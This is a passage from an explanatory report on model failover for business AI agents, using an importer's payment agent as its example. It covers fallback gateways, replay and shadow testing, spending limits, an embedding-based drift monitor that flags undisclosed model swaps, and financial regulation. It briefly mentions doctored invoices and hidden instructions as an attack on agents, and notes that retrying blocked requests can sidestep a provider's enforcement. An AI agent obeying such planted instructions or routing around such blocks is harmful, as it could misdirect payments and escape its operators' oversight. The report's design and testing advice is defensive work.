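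With the developer's fix, the program responds to that error by switching models. It skips the missing model for 24 hours, tries the other free models on the list, and then calls Google's Gemini directly. This suits an email filter, because a wrong label is easy to correct. It would be dangerous in the treasury agent, because the list includes both a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral one, and whichever answered could send money. The original bug at least stopped the agent. The importer can look for such gaps by sending a misspelled model name, a revoked key and a request that times out, then watching what the scaffold does.

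Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a more conservative design, in which the fallback is the same model on another company's servers. When a request to OpenAI fails with a server error or code 401, 403 or 404, the gateway can resend it to the same model on Microsoft's Azure. If at least 40% of OpenAI traffic fails within 60 seconds, the gateway sends all requests to Azure, then returns to OpenAI after 20 minutes if the service has recovered. When a reply is slow, the gateway sends a second request and uses whichever answer arrives first.

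Using the same model keeps earlier tests mostly relevant, but this design wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, which disappeared from every platform. Codes 401 and 403 can also mean that the provider has deliberately cut off the customer. Resending those requests helps if the block was a mistake, but otherwise the gateway is working around an enforcement decision, and a person should know about it. Salesforce does show customers the failovers in their audit logs.

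Salesforce claims 99.99% availability for its agents, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, but gives no measurements of how often failover occurred or whether the agents then completed their tasks correctly. The company plans to add Anthropic and Gemini models. If a request for an OpenAI model could then go to Claude, earlier tests would be a much weaker guide to how the fallback behaves.

### Should failover be automatic?

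If a model fails at 2 a.m., an agent without automatic failover may do nothing until somebody wakes up. Stopping an agent can also mean late wages or a missed discount. Handing the work to a person has risks too, because a bookkeeper who suddenly has to pay 40 invoices by hand may skip the duplicate check that the agent always ran. Most of an agent's steps are harmless, and stopping them all because a few are dangerous wastes much of the agent's value.

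On the other hand, the importer let its agent make payments because one particular model had proved reliable. Automatic failover gives another model that power within seconds, perhaps in the middle of a task, with nobody watching and with notes the new model may misread. A fraudster might even trigger the switch with a doctored invoice.

These objections are mostly about handing over authority, so the best compromise is usually to switch models automatically without automatically giving the fallback all of the original's permissions. The fallback can read, match and draft immediately, but payments wait unless it has passed the tests for them. An agent with a leveraged position can't wait as long, so its tested fallback might be allowed to reduce the position but never to increase it.

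### Testing and rollout

A second provider protects against an account block or a ban on one company, but not against something that disables both providers. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* reports that after the Fable 5 suspension, Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint suggested a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models. Joanna Chen, head of security at Dashlane, recommended building systems that let companies swap models, and knowing what data goes to whom. The importer would need to check beforehand that it is allowed to send suppliers' bank details to the second provider.

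A fallback model that passed its tests can later fail, because its provider can also change or retire it. The importer could send it a few low-risk invoices each week to check that the API key works, the account has credit and the replies still parse.

To test a model on recorded tasks, the importer gives it the prompts, carried state and tool results from old invoices, and intercepts its tool calls so that no money moves. The importer runs each invoice several times because the model's replies vary. Vyas and colleagues would judge the new model by whether the validator accepts its proposed actions, not by how closely its wording matches the old model's. For an invoice, the scaffold can check that the proposed payee and amount are correct.

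Replay can fail when the new model looks up a record that the old one never opened, because there is no stored result to return. The importer therefore needs a test copy of its database. Old invoices also include few cases of fraud, so the importer should add invented ones, such as changed bank details, hidden instructions, or a manager who demands payment without a purchase order.

A gradual rollout limits the damage from errors that these tests miss. The new model might handle 5% of the invoices at first, for example, and then a larger share. But a small company may learn very little this way. If the new model makes a costly mistake on 1% of invoices, it has to process about 300 for the importer to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. With 100 invoices a week, a model given 5% of them would take 60 weeks to process that many.

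In a shadow test, the new model processes every invoice but its payments don't go out, while the old model or a bookkeeper handles the real payments. The importer would reach 300 invoices in three weeks. A shadow test can't show what would have happened after a wrong payment, but it is probably the better first stage for this importer. An importer that starts the test only after losing its old model will have to rely on the bookkeeper for those three weeks.

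### Limits in code and orders placed in advance

Besides the €10,000 limit on a single payment, the importer's code could cap the daily total, allow payments only to approved accounts, and require a person to confirm any new bank details. These rules would apply whichever model is answering, but they wouldn't catch a mistake that stays within them, such as paying €4,200 for a €2,400 invoice, so the code should also compare the amount with the purchase order.

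Orders placed in advance protect the importer while no model is available. The importer could schedule wages and approved invoices with the bank several days early. If its bond fund trades on an exchange, it could also leave an order to sell once the price falls to a set level. However, the price may fall below that level before the order executes, and a scheduled payment will still go out even if the importer later disputes the invoice. Someone needs a list of these orders and the power to cancel them without the agent.

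### Running an open-weight model

If the importer has a copy of an open-weight model, no provider can withdraw it. Vyas and colleagues note that hosting a model locally also keeps business data private and removes dependence on a provider's service, but that these models reason less well for the same cost. How much the weaker reasoning matters depends on the job. Verint's open replacement did better than Claude 3 Haiku, but the importer would be replacing a much stronger model.

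Cost is a bigger obstacle for a small company. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes of memory just to store them at 16 bits each, so it won't fit on an ordinary office computer. If a suitable machine costs €2 an hour to rent, running it all month costs about €1,460. If a hosted model costs 10 cents per invoice, the importer would need to process about 14,600 invoices a month to break even.

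The importer could instead keep the weights and a tested setup in storage, and rent a machine only in an emergency. At the same assumed price, renting one for 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was absent, would cost €912. This works only if somebody has practised starting the model and a machine is available when many other companies may want one too.

The importer would also have to install security updates, fix faults, and retest the model whenever the software that runs it changes. A compressed copy is cheaper to run but may be less safe. The model would not be retired, but nobody would improve its resistance to new kinds of attack.

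### Suspending an agent after every model change

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that a financial institution suspend an agent immediately whenever the provider changes the underlying model. The institution would then discard its old record of the agent's normal behaviour, repeat the full set of tests, and reinstate the agent only if it passes. They allow no exceptions for agents in the two highest of their three risk tiers. A treasury agent that makes payments without approval would probably belong in one of those two tiers.

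The paper gives no figure for the downtime, but its requirements allow a rough estimate. An agent in the top tier needs at least 500 recorded chains of reasoning, at least 10% of which people must review. At ten minutes each, 50 reviews take more than eight hours. With the other tests and some repeats, the agent might be offline for two working days. OpenAI updated its alias "chat-latest" four times between May and October 2026, so an agent that used it and was retested after each update would have been offline for about eight working days.

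A pinned snapshot avoids most of this downtime, since the institution can test the next version while the old one is still running. Suspension causes long downtime mainly when a change is unannounced or the old model has already gone. An absolute suspension rule can also be dangerous in those cases. If a suspended agent holds a leveraged position, something still has to be able to reduce it, so the rule should exempt protective actions. If a bank runs 17 agents on one model, they would all stop on the same day.

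The rule also depends on noticing the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj detect new versions by checking the provider's API, which misses undisclosed substitutions. They have a separate monitor that could catch some of these. It uses an embedding model to turn each chain of reasoning into a vector (a list of numbers). With g for the average vector from the tests and p for the average from recent work, the drift is

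D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖‖p‖)

If D exceeds a threshold δ, a person reviews the agent while it keeps working. If D exceeds 1.5δ, or the review takes too long, the system suspends the agent and every agent that depends on it.

The threshold has to allow for the size of each sample. The naive method splits the 500 test runs into halves and measures how much the halves differ by chance, which gives a variance proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. The real comparison is between 500 test runs and 100 recent ones, so its variance is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Because of this extra noise, the naive threshold wrongly flagged about 90% of unchanged top-tier agents. After Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected it, the threshold flagged all seven agents that had drifted in a simulation and none of the other ten.

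That simulation used artificial vectors and a large drift, with no language model, so it isn't evidence that the monitor would catch a real switch. The method also needs the model's written reasoning, which the main providers don't fully reveal and which may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### What regulators require

The importer sells furniture, so these financial rules don't bind it. A bank that ran the same agent would have more obligations.

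The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. Under Article 28, these strategies must consider that the supplier might fail or its service might get worse (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). The Dutch financial regulator AFM also lists early termination of the contract. A bank whose payments depended on a hosted model would therefore have to plan for a ban and a decline in quality as well as an outage.

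DORA also requires firms to test their exit plans. According to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a firm needs a separate plan for each such contract and must be able to leave without disrupting its business or breaching its regulatory duties. But DORA sets no standard for how accurate or safe a replacement model must be.

US banks have guidance instead of a comparable rule. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It excludes generative and agentic AI. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. Under the guidance, a bank that urgently needs a covered model may use it before validating it, but should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same approach would be sensible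 for an emergency fallback.

On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help examiners assess generative and agentic AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the framework's risk tiers consider factors such as whether an action is reversible and how independently the agent acts, and warns that testing a system once may not be enough when a supplier can modify it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that a bank's inventory could list the provider, permissions and failover arrangements for each use.

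The framework creates no new requirements, but in June examiners were already questioning banks about kill switches and contingency plans, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

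The EU AI Act matters more for agents that make decisions about people. Its high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness, but not ones that only pay suppliers. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, employers that use one will have to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer that replaces the model inside a system it bought takes on the provider's legal duties if the change counts as a "substantial modification". Automatic failover to a model the original provider never assessed could have the same result.
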